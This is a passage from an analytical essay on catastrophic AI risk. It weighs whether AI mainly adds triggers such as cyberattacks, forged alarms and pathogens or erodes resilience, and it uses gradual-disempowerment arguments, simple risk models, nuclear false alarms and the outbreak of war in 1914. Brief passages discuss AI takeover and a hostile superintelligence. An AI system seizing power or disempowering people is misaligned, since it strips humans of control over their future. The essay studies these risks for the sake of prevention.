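In the most extreme version of this view, catastrophe requires no trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

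The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. People have money to spend mainly because they work, so companies make things that people want.

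If AI replaces most human labour, people stop earning wages, and companies have less reason to care what they want. A state that is funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that holds back from using AI may fall behind its rivals. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it easier for AI to take them over.

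Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich. This could happen if AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Absolute disempowerment could easily kill more than a tenth of humanity. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody but would still be an existential catastrophe in Toby Ord's sense, much like the bloodless takeover Paul Christiano describes.

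Disempowerment counts as a loss of resilience because people would lose their adaptive capacity. They might see that a policy was harming them but be unable to change it. Disempowerment is the limiting case because the erosion is itself the catastrophe, so there are no separate triggers to hold fixed. For the same reason, we can't use it to learn whether erosion makes cyberattacks or pandemics more dangerous.

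It also requires much more capable AI than the MISTER scenario does. AI can damage trust through deepfakes even if it can't run a company well, but people keep some bargaining power as long as the economy needs them for important work. If AI becomes capable enough to do that work, the trigger view's worry about superintelligence also becomes more pressing, so evidence of rapid progress does not favour either view.

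### Would people recover?

Humanity has recovered from every past collapse of a civilization, but Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as happened with COVID-19.

The pandemic showed that a shock can spread quickly, but it reached almost every country without causing civilization to collapse, so it is poor evidence that global shocks are irreversible. Liu and colleagues offer a better reason for concern, which is that formerly separate civilizations have merged into one. When an ancient state collapsed, others carried on, and survivors could trade with or learn from them. After a global collapse, there might be no such states left.

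Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason: even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that ran on AI labour would not face that limit, so it might neglect its people indefinitely. This reply depends on the assumption that AI can replace nearly everyone.

The objection mostly concerns extinction and permanent ruin, but a collapse that killed a quarter of humanity would be a catastrophe even if the survivors' grandchildren fully rebuilt society.

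### Can anyone test it?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful, since nobody can predict the combined effect of many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because AI interacts with society in complicated ways. She wants researchers to monitor these interactions, look for early warning signs and build computer simulations.

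This answer is incomplete, because a realistic hypothesis can still be untestable, and a simulation mostly reflects its builders' assumptions until they check it against real events. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to identify the critical thresholds or add up the smaller risks. Her diagram of the accumulative pathway also includes temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not count against the hypothesis.

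*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the disempowerment argument and breaks gradual loss of control into a chain of steps. In this chain, more capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. This makes the hypothesis easier to test, because economists can check each step separately. The chain would break, for instance, if displaced workers found other jobs or if governments replaced their lost income.

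Researchers could test resilience itself by measuring recovery times. Lawrence and colleagues write that a stress shows up in the growing time and expense of recovering from shocks. If reliance on AI erodes resilience, hospitals that depend heavily on it should take longer to recover from the same kind of failure than similar hospitals that don't. Faster recovery would count against the hypothesis, at least for hospitals.

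In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggests learning from banking. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would still have enough capital and cash after a sudden shock. Similar tests might work for other institutions. For example, a power company could switch off its AI tools during a drill and time how long its staff take to restore supply.

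Regulators could use tests like these to identify which sectors were becoming more fragile, but not to estimate the probability of global collapse. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### Crises that lead to reform

The Cascade Institute's work on stresses belongs to a wider literature on *polycrisis*, the idea that crises in different global systems feed one another and do more harm together than they would separately. Critics think the idea leaves out how people respond. The historian Harold James (2024) argues that periods of overlapping crises are nothing new and tend to produce innovations that can make societies richer and safer. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2024) prefers the word "polytunity" because she thinks the upheaval gives people a chance to rethink how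 countries develop. One crisis can even help with another. The war in Ukraine strengthened the case for climate policy by disrupting Russian energy supplies, after which the European Commission proposed raising its renewable energy target for 2030 from 40 to 45 percent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He says that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks, based on history, that inventors only make a technology available and people then decide whether to use it. He also points out that people act on what they expect. Depositors who think a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to ruin their lives may organize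 against it before it does.

The criticism is partly fair. Citizens do resist in Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, but their resistance only leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, while workers who are no longer needed would lose the power to strike. This is a good reason to expect opposition to fail late in the process, but a weaker one to expect it to fail early on, while most people still have jobs and governments still depend on their taxes.

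Early opposition may not arise if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to bring about stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves fell below a critical level. Reform came, as James would expect, but only after the financial crisis, which would be too late if a collapse were irreversible.

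Cautious regulators might not solve this problem either. Vredenburgh notes that each new use of AI may bring clear benefits and add very little risk. A regulator who judges them one at a time could reasonably approve every one, even if together they are dangerous.

Opposition to AI can also do damage. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and thinks the resulting conflict could be among the most serious disruptions. A movement against AI might therefore slow the erosion of resilience or divide a country further.

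Past crises give mixed evidence on whether reform would come in time. The financial crisis led to stress tests for banks, but Lawrence and colleagues think health systems came out of the pandemic no better prepared. Reform seems most likely after a harm that is sudden, visible and survivable, such as a cyberattack that blacks out one region for a week. People are less likely to demand action when engineers slowly forget how to run a grid by hand, or when slightly fewer citizens believe official warnings each year.

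## The view that the two multiply and cannot be ranked apart

A third view is that AI both adds triggers and erodes resilience, and that each effect makes the other more dangerous. The first two views assume that someone could in principle weigh these effects against each other. But if risk is the number of triggers multiplied by the chance that each one escalates, then when both rise, part of the increase comes from the two together, and it seems arbitrary to credit that part to either.

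### AI as a risk factor

Toby Ord's concept of an *existential risk factor* suits this view best. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it does not cause one itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which might push governments to develop more dangerous weapons and to stop cooperating on other dangers.

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much existential risk would fall without it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guesses that ruling out great-power war would cut existential risk over the next century by about a tenth. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war would account for a risk of about one in 60, far more than asteroids do. He adds that the shares of different factors need not sum to the total, because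 factors overlap and removing one reduces how much risk removing another would eliminate.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to deploying. They trace its effects on power relations between states, companies and citizens, and on the information people receive. AI might add triggers for pandemics by helping malicious people design pathogens. It might also erode resilience to them if the algorithms that select social media posts spread conspiracy theories about vaccines, so that fewer people protect themselves and an outbreak is harder to contain.

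AI can't change how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt, so it could add to the danger from them only by weakening the response, for instance if polarized politicians could not agree on a plan. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't quantify any of these pathways, and they deliberately leave out AI's benefits. Their paper makes it plausible that AI acts on both factors, but it doesn't show that AI raises the total risk.

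Ord calls the concept of a risk factor dangerous because almost anything that people already consider important, including better schools, affects existential risk somehow. The concept could therefore lead people to drop specific, neglected problems for popular causes where their work makes little difference. A useful analysis of AI as a risk factor has to estimate how much it changes each part of the product.

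### Two models of nuclear war

In its simplest form the model is:

yearly risk = r × p

Here r is the trigger rate and p is the escalation probability. The formula is an approximation that works when rp is small. If triggers arrive independently at a steady rate, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−rp), which differs from rp by only about one part in 2,000 when rp is 0.001.

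Researchers developed models of this kind for nuclear war long before anyone applied them to AI. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, could find no estimate of how often nuclear deterrence should be expected to fail, so he made one in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only crises over Cuba, and therefore calls his result a lower bound. A course handout from 2012, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains his four steps:

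1. Three events in 50 years could have started a Cuban crisis, which is 6 percent a year. One was the US deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961.
2. One of the three did lead to a crisis, so he puts that chance at one in three. Major Cuban crises should then occur at a rate of 2 percent a year.
3. The chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10 to 50 percent.
4. The chance that this first use leads to full-scale war is also 10 to 50 percent.

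Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Hellman can multiply them because each is the probability of a step given that the previous one has happened.

The first two numbers are based on history and the last two on judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy thought they were about 1 percent. Hellman gave Bundy's figure little weight because US officials did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes.

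In Hellman's model, the values of r and p depend on what counts as a trigger. If the trigger is the initiating event, r is 6 percent and p is between 0.3 and 8 percent. If the trigger is the crisis itself, r is 2 percent and p is between 1 and 25 percent. The overall risk is the same, but the definition can change which factor AI affects. For example, if AI-written rumours made a dispute over missile bases more likely to become a crisis, they would raise p under the first definition and r under the second. Ranking the two factors therefore requires first defining a trigger.

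Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled one route in more detail, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. In normal times a false alarm has to pass several checks. Operators look into any signal from one kind of sensor, such as a satellite. If a second kind, such as radar, confirms it, they call a more senior conference, and only a high-confidence warning goes to the president. Between 1977 and 1983, the US system produced 43 to 255 alarms each year that operators looked into, and either none or two each year that led to the more senior conference.

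The model gives an average risk of 2 percent a year and a median of 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the simulated results between 0.02 and 7 percent. It relies on alarm data that were already three decades old in 2013 and on the assumption that the Russian system works much like the American one.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated what would happen if leaders had more time. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, missiles would take longer to arrive, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, even though false alarms would be just as frequent. In a version of the model where leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median risk would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 percent.

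Time has such a large effect because, in the model, the share of alarms still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If, to use invented numbers, operators need two minutes on average and have ten, they fail to resolve 0.7 percent of alarms. If they have only five minutes, they fail to resolve 8 percent. Halving the time makes failure about twelve times as likely in this example, so if AI shortened decision time in a crisis, p could rise by a much larger factor than the time fell.

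### Splitting a rise in risk

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous trigger occurs every two years on average, so r is 0.5, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of ending in catastrophe, so p is 0.002. The risk is 0.001 a year. If AI then triples r to 1.5 and raises p by half, to 0.003, the risk rises by 0.0035 to 0.0045 a year.

The risk would have risen by 0.002 if AI had only added triggers, and by 0.0005 if it had only made escalation more likely. Together these account for 0.0025 of the rise. The remaining 0.001 is the interaction, which requires both effects because it comes from the extra triggers also being more likely to escalate.

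How much of the rise comes from triggers depends on how the interaction is divided between triggers and eroded resilience. The table shows three ways to divide it, both for this case and for one where AI raises p by 80 percent instead of 50.

| Interaction goes to | Triggers (p up 50%) | Escalation (p up 50%) | Triggers (p up 80%) | Escalation (p up 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 |
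| Half to each | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 0.0016 |
| Escalation | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |

In the first case, triggers always rank first, but the ratio of their share to escalation's ranges from 4:3 to 6:1, depending on how the interaction is divided. In the second case, the ranking also depends on that division, and escalation ranks first if the whole interaction is assigned to it.

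The one-sided rules correspond to different orders of events. If triggers multiply first and resilience erodes afterwards, the risk in the first case rises from 0.001 to 0.003 and then to 0.0045, so the erosion seems to add 0.0015. If the erosion comes first, it seems to add only 0.0005. AI may well be doing both at once, in which case the order of events can't determine how much of the added risk to attribute to each.

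This is a good argument against statements such as "80 percent of the added risk comes from triggers", but a weaker one against ranking the two at all. Ord's button gives a definite answer in both cases. In the first, undoing AI's effect on triggers would lower the risk from 0.0045 to 0.0015, a reduction of 0.003, while undoing its effect on escalation would lower it only to 0.003, a reduction of 0.0015. The two reductions add up to more than the whole rise because each includes the interaction, which is the overlap Ord describes, but the first is still twice as large as the second.

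The same holds for any figures in this simple model. Undoing AI's effect on one factor divides the risk by however much AI had multiplied that factor, so undoing the larger increase always helps more. In both cases AI tripled the triggers and multiplied the other factor by only 1.5 or 1.8, so triggers matter more. The two would tie only if AI had multiplied both by the same amount.

A government also has to consider costs, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise. Halving p might be cheaper than halving r, even if AI had raised only r.

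The model can also mislead if analysts lump different triggers together. In a world with 0.5 military standoffs a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe, and 100 cyberattacks a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, almost all the risk comes from the standoffs. If AI triples the cyberattacks, the total number of triggers nearly triples, while the average chance that a trigger escalates falls by about two thirds. It would look as though AI had brought far more triggers and made society much more resilient, when the risk had barely changed. Analysts therefore have to estimate r and p for each kind of trigger and add up the products, as Barrett and colleagues do for ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorism.

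### Shocks and thresholds

So far r and p have been separate numbers that AI can change one at a time. A model with a threshold shows why they may not be separate. In this model, every shock has a size, S, and R is the largest shock that a society can absorb. A catastrophe follows whenever S is greater than R.

Suppose also that large shocks follow a power law, as the energy released by earthquakes roughly does. The chance that a shock exceeds a given size then falls in proportion to that size raised to the power −a, where the exponent a describes how quickly shocks become rarer as they get larger. This gives:

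yearly risk ∝ r × R^(−a)

If a is 1, shocks twice as large are half as common, and halving resilience (R) doubles the risk. If a is 2, shocks twice as large are a quarter as common, and halving R quadruples the risk, the same increase as facing four times as many shocks.

The exponent a therefore matters to the dispute between the two earlier views. If a is small, enormous shocks are relatively common and resilience makes less difference, which is close to what people who fear an AI takeover have in mind. Halving R when a is 0.5, for example, raises the risk by only about 40 percent. If a is large, most shocks that could cause a collapse are only just big enough to do so, and a modest loss of resilience allows many more shocks to cause one.

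AI could also change the exponent, a. Suppose a society can withstand shocks up to 100 times the size of the smallest one counted. If a is 2, one shock in 10,000 is too large for it. If AI makes large shocks relatively more common, so that a falls to 1.5, one in 1,000 is too large. The risk rises tenfold even though the number of shocks and the society's resilience are unchanged. Someone who only counted shocks each year would miss this effect.

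In the threshold model, a loss of resilience also turns harmless events into triggers. If R falls from 100 to 50, every shock between those sizes becomes a potential cause of collapse.

The nuclear warning systems that Barrett and colleagues modelled work in a similar way. In calm periods, operators dismiss dozens or hundreds of single-sensor alarms every year. During a crisis, one alarm that nobody can explain in time may be enough to put a launch decision before a leader. Officers may even suspect sabotage when a sensor breaks, and treat the fault as a sign of attack. In the model, the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time, but about half of the average risk comes from those periods.

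Tension makes these alarms dangerous without making them more frequent, so tension is part of vulnerability, and r should also include alarms that occur in calm periods.

Triggers can also change resilience. A hospital that has just recovered from one cyberattack may have no money or rested staff left for the next. If so, doubling the number of attacks more than doubles the danger. One war can also make another more likely. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman writes that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would create an international crisis, raising the risk of war between the United States and Russia or China. But people may learn from a shock they survive. Hellman considered lowering his one in three figure because leaders might have learned from the 1962 Cuban crisis, but kept it because later governments had again taken steps that could have started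 another.

### Objections to the product

Nobody knows the original risk, but ranking AI's two effects doesn't require knowing it, since it cancels out when we compare how much AI has multiplied each factor. The ranking does require estimates of those two multiplications, which are also very uncertain. Barrett and colleagues checked their estimate of the risk against the historical record and found that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war could rule out only an average risk above about 8 percent a year. A tripling of r could easily go unnoticed within such a range.

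*A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four members of a research competition, goes further. It argues that nobody can check probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes, and that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. The essay suggests first bringing resilience up to an acceptable level, for example by securing supplies of food, water and medicine, and only then working on particular risks. This would help against unforeseen dangers, but it still involves guesswork, because storing food is worthwhile only if many of the likely catastrophes would leave people alive to eat it. Proponents of the trigger view believe a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors.

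A more technical objection is that triggers may cluster. Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as independent events that occur at a constant rate, but real danger comes in bursts. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably carried more than 10 percent of the risk of nuclear war over a 66-year period, although it made up only 0.13 percent of that time.

Clustering matters most when r and p rise together. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm, with an r of 0.2 and a p of 0.001, and that every tenth year is tense, with an r of 3.2 and a p of 0.011. The yearly averages are 0.5 and 0.002, the same as in the worked example, and multiplying them gives a risk of 0.001. Multiplying r by p for each year and then averaging the results gives 0.0037, almost four times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the tense years.

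Attackers could make this worse by choosing when to strike. Barrett and colleagues assume that terrorists would strike during a US-Russian crisis only by coincidence, but concede that this may be wrong. NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that hackers could plant a false report of an attack in a country's warning system and blame an innocent state, at a time when leaders have only minutes to decide. If AI made such hacking easier and also heightened international tension, its two effects would tend to occur together. Simply multiplying them would then understate the danger, and it would be harder to tell which effect was responsible.

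Ord is doubtful about arguments that depend on two things going wrong at once. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding, so the combination adds little risk unless something makes them occur together. He was talking about climate change and pandemics, but the point also applies to a major cyberattack striking a badly weakened society. AI might be a common cause in that case, because it could produce both the attack and the weakness. Anyone who relies on this argument has to show that the two coincide, not just list ways in which AI might cause each of them.

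The product formula fits gradual erosion worst. The disempowerment scenario needs no trigger, so r could be zero and the formula would give a risk of zero even as people permanently lost control of their future. The threshold model instead overstates the risk as R approaches zero, because its result grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

The multiplicative view can account for erosion that ends with a trigger, but a risk estimate for a single year can miss it. Suppose two societies each face a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe this year. The probability that a trigger escalates stays the same in one society but doubles every decade in the other as people lose skills and trust. Over 50 years, the first has about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the second about a 35 percent chance.

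## Whether another trigger would have come along anyway

In the product model, doubling the number of triggers doubles the risk. But if two countries are so hostile that almost any clash would start a war, and clashes happen every few months, an extra clash caused by AI only brings the war forward a little. The outcome would then depend on resilience, as Lawrence and Homer-Dixon assume when they warn against "trigger fixation". If suitable triggers are rare, though, each one AI adds could cause a catastrophe that would otherwise never have happened.

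Over T years, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−rpT). If two governments will be ready for war for three years and would use any border clash as an excuse, p is 1. With two clashes a year, the chance of war is 99.8 percent, and doubling the number of clashes can hardly raise it. With one clash every 30 years, the chance is about 10 percent, and doubling the number raises it to 18 percent.

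A trigger is replaceable only if others like it are both frequent and likely to escalate. If 100 false alarms occur each year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a war, the three-year risk is 0.3 percent, and doubling the alarms doubles it. Each alarm therefore still adds to the risk, even though alarms are frequent.

### Pretexts as streetcars

In February 1965, Viet Cong fighters attacked a barracks for American military advisers at Pleiku in South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, responded by urging sustained bombing of North Vietnam. He later compared such attacks to streetcars, because he could count on another coming along when he needed a pretext.

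In a memo to the president, excerpted by the historian KC Johnson in *Vietnam & Cold War*, Bundy justified the bombing by citing "the whole Viet Cong campaign of violence and terror", so his policy did not depend on the attack on Pleiku in particular. Preventing that attack would probably have delayed the bombing by weeks or months.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change*, argued that many theories explain wars by alliances or the balance of power and wrongly take it for granted that something will set them off. In a later book chapter, *Contingency, catalysts and nonlinear change*, he contrasts wars with nuclear chain reactions. A lump of uranium contains trillions of atoms, so physicists can be sure that some will decay at any moment and start the reaction. But international politics involves only a few governments,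 so the conditions that favour war may pass before a suitable incident occurs.

### The case of 1914

The First World War is the main test case. On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Another conspirator had already thrown a bomb at the archduke's car that morning and missed. Princip got his chance because the cars ahead took a wrong turn and the archduke's driver stopped to back up. By early August, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

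Lebow argues that the assassination was much more than an excuse. It convinced Austrian leaders that they had to respond with force, and it outraged the Austrian and German emperors. It may have persuaded the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to risk a war he had previously rejected. It also helped him win over Germany's socialists, whose support he considered essential. And it let German leaders move towards war in small steps while telling themselves that others were responsible.

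The assassination also removed the leading opponent of war in Vienna. Franz Ferdinand believed that an attack on Serbia would bring in Russia and that the army was not ready. The historian Samuel Williamson imagines the assassin killing Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead. Potiorek favoured war, so his death would have weakened the war party, and Franz Ferdinand would have been alive to argue for restraint.

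William Thompson, another political scientist, replied in *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), which finds the causes of the war in several rivalries that came to a head together. In a chapter in the same book as Lebow's, Thompson writes that Lebow's own account of converging causes is more convincing than his emphasis on catalysts. Lebow describes three such causes:

- Germany feared that it would soon be unable to defeat France and Russia one at a time.
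- Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia's growing power in the Balkans.
- Russia had backed down in a crisis over Bosnia in 1909 and was determined not to do so again.

If these pressures were strong enough, another Balkan crisis could have had the same result.

The years before 1914 count against the simplest version of the streetcar view, which holds that any incident would have led to war. Europe had plenty of pretexts in those years, but governments did not act on them. Austria considered attacking Serbia in December 1912, in the spring of 1913 and again that October, and decided against it each time. German leaders also turned down several pleas for war from their generals between 1905 and 1914.

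Thompson's view is consistent with this evidence, because the rivalries may not have reached a crisis until 1914. German generals expected Russia's new railways to make their war plan unworkable by 1916 or 1917, so each year gave them more reason to fight soon. Lebow replies that the same deadline could have brought peace, because once the plan was unworkable, Germany might have adopted a defensive one and lost its reason to strike first. Russia or Austria-Hungary might also have been too busy with unrest at home to fight abroad.

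Lebow is very probably right that there would have been no war in the summer of 1914 without the assassination, but it is much less clear that Europe would have stayed at peace until 1917. Another crisis would have had to overcome Franz Ferdinand's opposition to war, so most incidents probably could not have replaced this one. But Lebow's list of the assassination's effects is weaker evidence than it seems, because any event looks irreplaceable when described in enough detail. A different crisis might have led the same governments to war in a different way.

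Even the assassination did not make war certain. Jack Levy argues in *The role of necessary conditions in the outbreak of World War I* that Germany supported an Austrian attack because it expected Britain to stay neutral. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned Germany otherwise on 29 July, the day after Austria declared war on Serbia, and that night Germany began pressing Austria for restraint. Levy thinks that an informal warning before Austria's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, or perhaps as late as 27 July, would have averted the war, at least for a time.

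Austria also took a month to declare war, partly because many of its soldiers were on leave for the harvest. A quick, limited strike might have stayed local while Europe still sympathized with Austria, but much of that sympathy had gone by the time it declared war. The probability of escalation therefore depended on decisions people made after the trigger.

Lebow draws a distinction that explains why Pleiku and Sarajevo seem so different. Some leaders are already looking for an excuse for war and will invent one if their enemies do not provide it, as Hitler did in 1939, so preventing an incident achieves little. In other cases, the event itself changes what leaders are willing to risk, and preventing it may prevent a war.

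### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Researchers who study industrial accidents have a similar debate. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly causes the next and leaves little time to intervene.

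In a complex and tightly coupled system, a stuck valve and a misleading gauge can combine to cause a disaster. Repairing the valve does not help much, because some other pair of small faults will combine later. Perrow's trivial faults are therefore much like Bundy's streetcars, and the system's complexity and tight coupling are forms of vulnerability.

Researchers in the high-reliability school, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, are more optimistic. They studied organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the school's recommendations, which include independent backup channels, constant training, learning from near misses, and giving the people closest to a danger the authority to act quickly. However, Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*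 (2011) that the school's findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

Both schools expect small faults to keep occurring. They disagree about whether a well-run organization can keep p close to zero for decades.

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had disciplined staff, generous budgets and a very strong reason to avoid an accident. Sagan still concluded that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe.

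He gives three reasons in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*. Backup devices in a complex system often share a hidden flaw, so they can fail together. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. People in the organization have their own narrow interests, which limits how much they learn from accidents.

Some of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airbase in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

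Three days later, a radar crew was running a test tape of a missile attack when a satellite appeared near Cuba, and the crew reported a real launch. Officers realized the mistake only when no explosion followed.

No accidental nuclear war has happened, so defenders of the high-reliability school can argue that some check worked every time. Sagan's cases weaken this argument because the check was sometimes improvised or came too late to matter. If the Wisconsin officer had reached the runway a few minutes later, the aircraft would have taken off.

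### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's systems had treated a drill as real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents, says the apparent cause was a routine test of an overworked computer system. A later Archive publication says the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

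According to Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

Three more malfunctions followed in May and June 1980. On 3 June, a faulty computer chip produced another apparent attack. According to *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980*, a page on the private document site The Black Vault, the operators were suspicious because the missile count on their screens changed erratically, from 2 to 0 and then to 200.

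Three days later, the computers produced almost the same false data. A memo in the White House files, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained this alarm without repeating the high-level conference call of 3 June. Some bomber crews still started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

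The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

Petrov's alarm came at a dangerous time. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 report in which the president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. An officer who expected war might well have believed the satellite alarm.

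These incidents amount to at least five serious false alarms in under four years, none of which led to war. This is weak evidence about p. Even if each alarm had carried an independent 45 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would have been 5 percent.

Counting minor alarms gives a better estimate of the chance that an alarm leads to war. Barrett and colleagues' figures imply that American operators investigated at least 301 alarms between 1977 and 1983. If none of 301 independent alarms leads to war, that chance is probably below 1 percent. This upper limit is still loose, because 43 alarms a year at 1 percent each would cause a war about every two years.

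Perrow was right that the causes were trivial and unrelated, so preventing any one of them would have made little difference to r. A test, a worn chip and sunlit cloud had nothing in common except that each could make a warning system falsely report an attack.

Mostly, p stayed low because people could check an alarm against something else. The faulty chip affected the missile count on the screens but not the radars, and Petrov could compare the satellite's report with what he knew about how a war would start. The alarm of 6 June 1980 gives some support to both schools. Officers handled it at a lower level than the alarm three days earlier, perhaps because they had learned from that one, but they had not stopped the same fault from happening again.

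False alarms are therefore frequent, but not replaceable in the way that Pleiku was. Nobody was waiting to use one as an excuse, and people stopped almost all of them early. If AI doubled the number of false alarms and the checks stayed the same, the risk of war from false alarms would roughly double.

### Which AI triggers have substitutes

A government that already wants to fight can usually find another pretext if a particular border incident doesn't happen. Suppose an autonomous drone strays across a border and shoots at a patrol. A government looking for a pretext would use the incident, but without it could wait for the next clash between soldiers or invent one. In that case, AI would affect when the war starts more than whether it does. The same incident matters more if neither government wants to fight, especially if it kills someone whose death changes what leaders are willing to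 risk.

In a town where people already hear false stories about a hated minority every week, many other rumours could probably have set off the same riot as a fabricated video. Removing that video would do less to prevent riots than improving relations between the two groups or training the police. But each additional forgery that makes a government believe for ten minutes that missiles are on their way adds to the danger, much as a false alarm does.

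Some AI triggers could be new because they defeat the checks that stopped earlier ones. A hacker who used AI to forge matching signals on a satellite, a radar and a screen would create an event that ordinary faults, such as a worn chip, do not produce.

Whether another trigger would have come along anyway depends partly on the scale of the cyberattack. Storms and equipment failures regularly black out single regions, so a society that cannot cope with a regional blackout will probably face one with or without AI. But ordinary accidents would not destroy control systems on three continents in one night, as a large enough cyberattack might.

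If nobody makes and releases a new engineered virus, no other event will infect people with it. Nature produces new viruses, but it may never produce one that combines the traits an attacker would choose, such as easy spread, a long incubation period and a high death rate. Good hospitals would still save lives after a release, but preventing the release would prevent the pandemic rather than postpone it.

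Although the pathogen is not replaceable, the people who might release it can be. If AI enables one group to make such a virus, arresting its members may end the danger, but if thousands of groups can make it, another may succeed a year after the police stop the first. Preventing individual attacks then only causes a delay, as it would have at Pleiku. Restricting access to the capability can still prevent the catastrophe, because it stops all the groups at once.

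The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover. No natural event would have the same effect, but if one company abandons a dangerous system, a competitor may build a similar one. A pause by a single company could do little more than delay a takeover, unless its competitors also stop or use the time to make their systems safe.

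## What AI has so far added to attacks and accidents, and to defence

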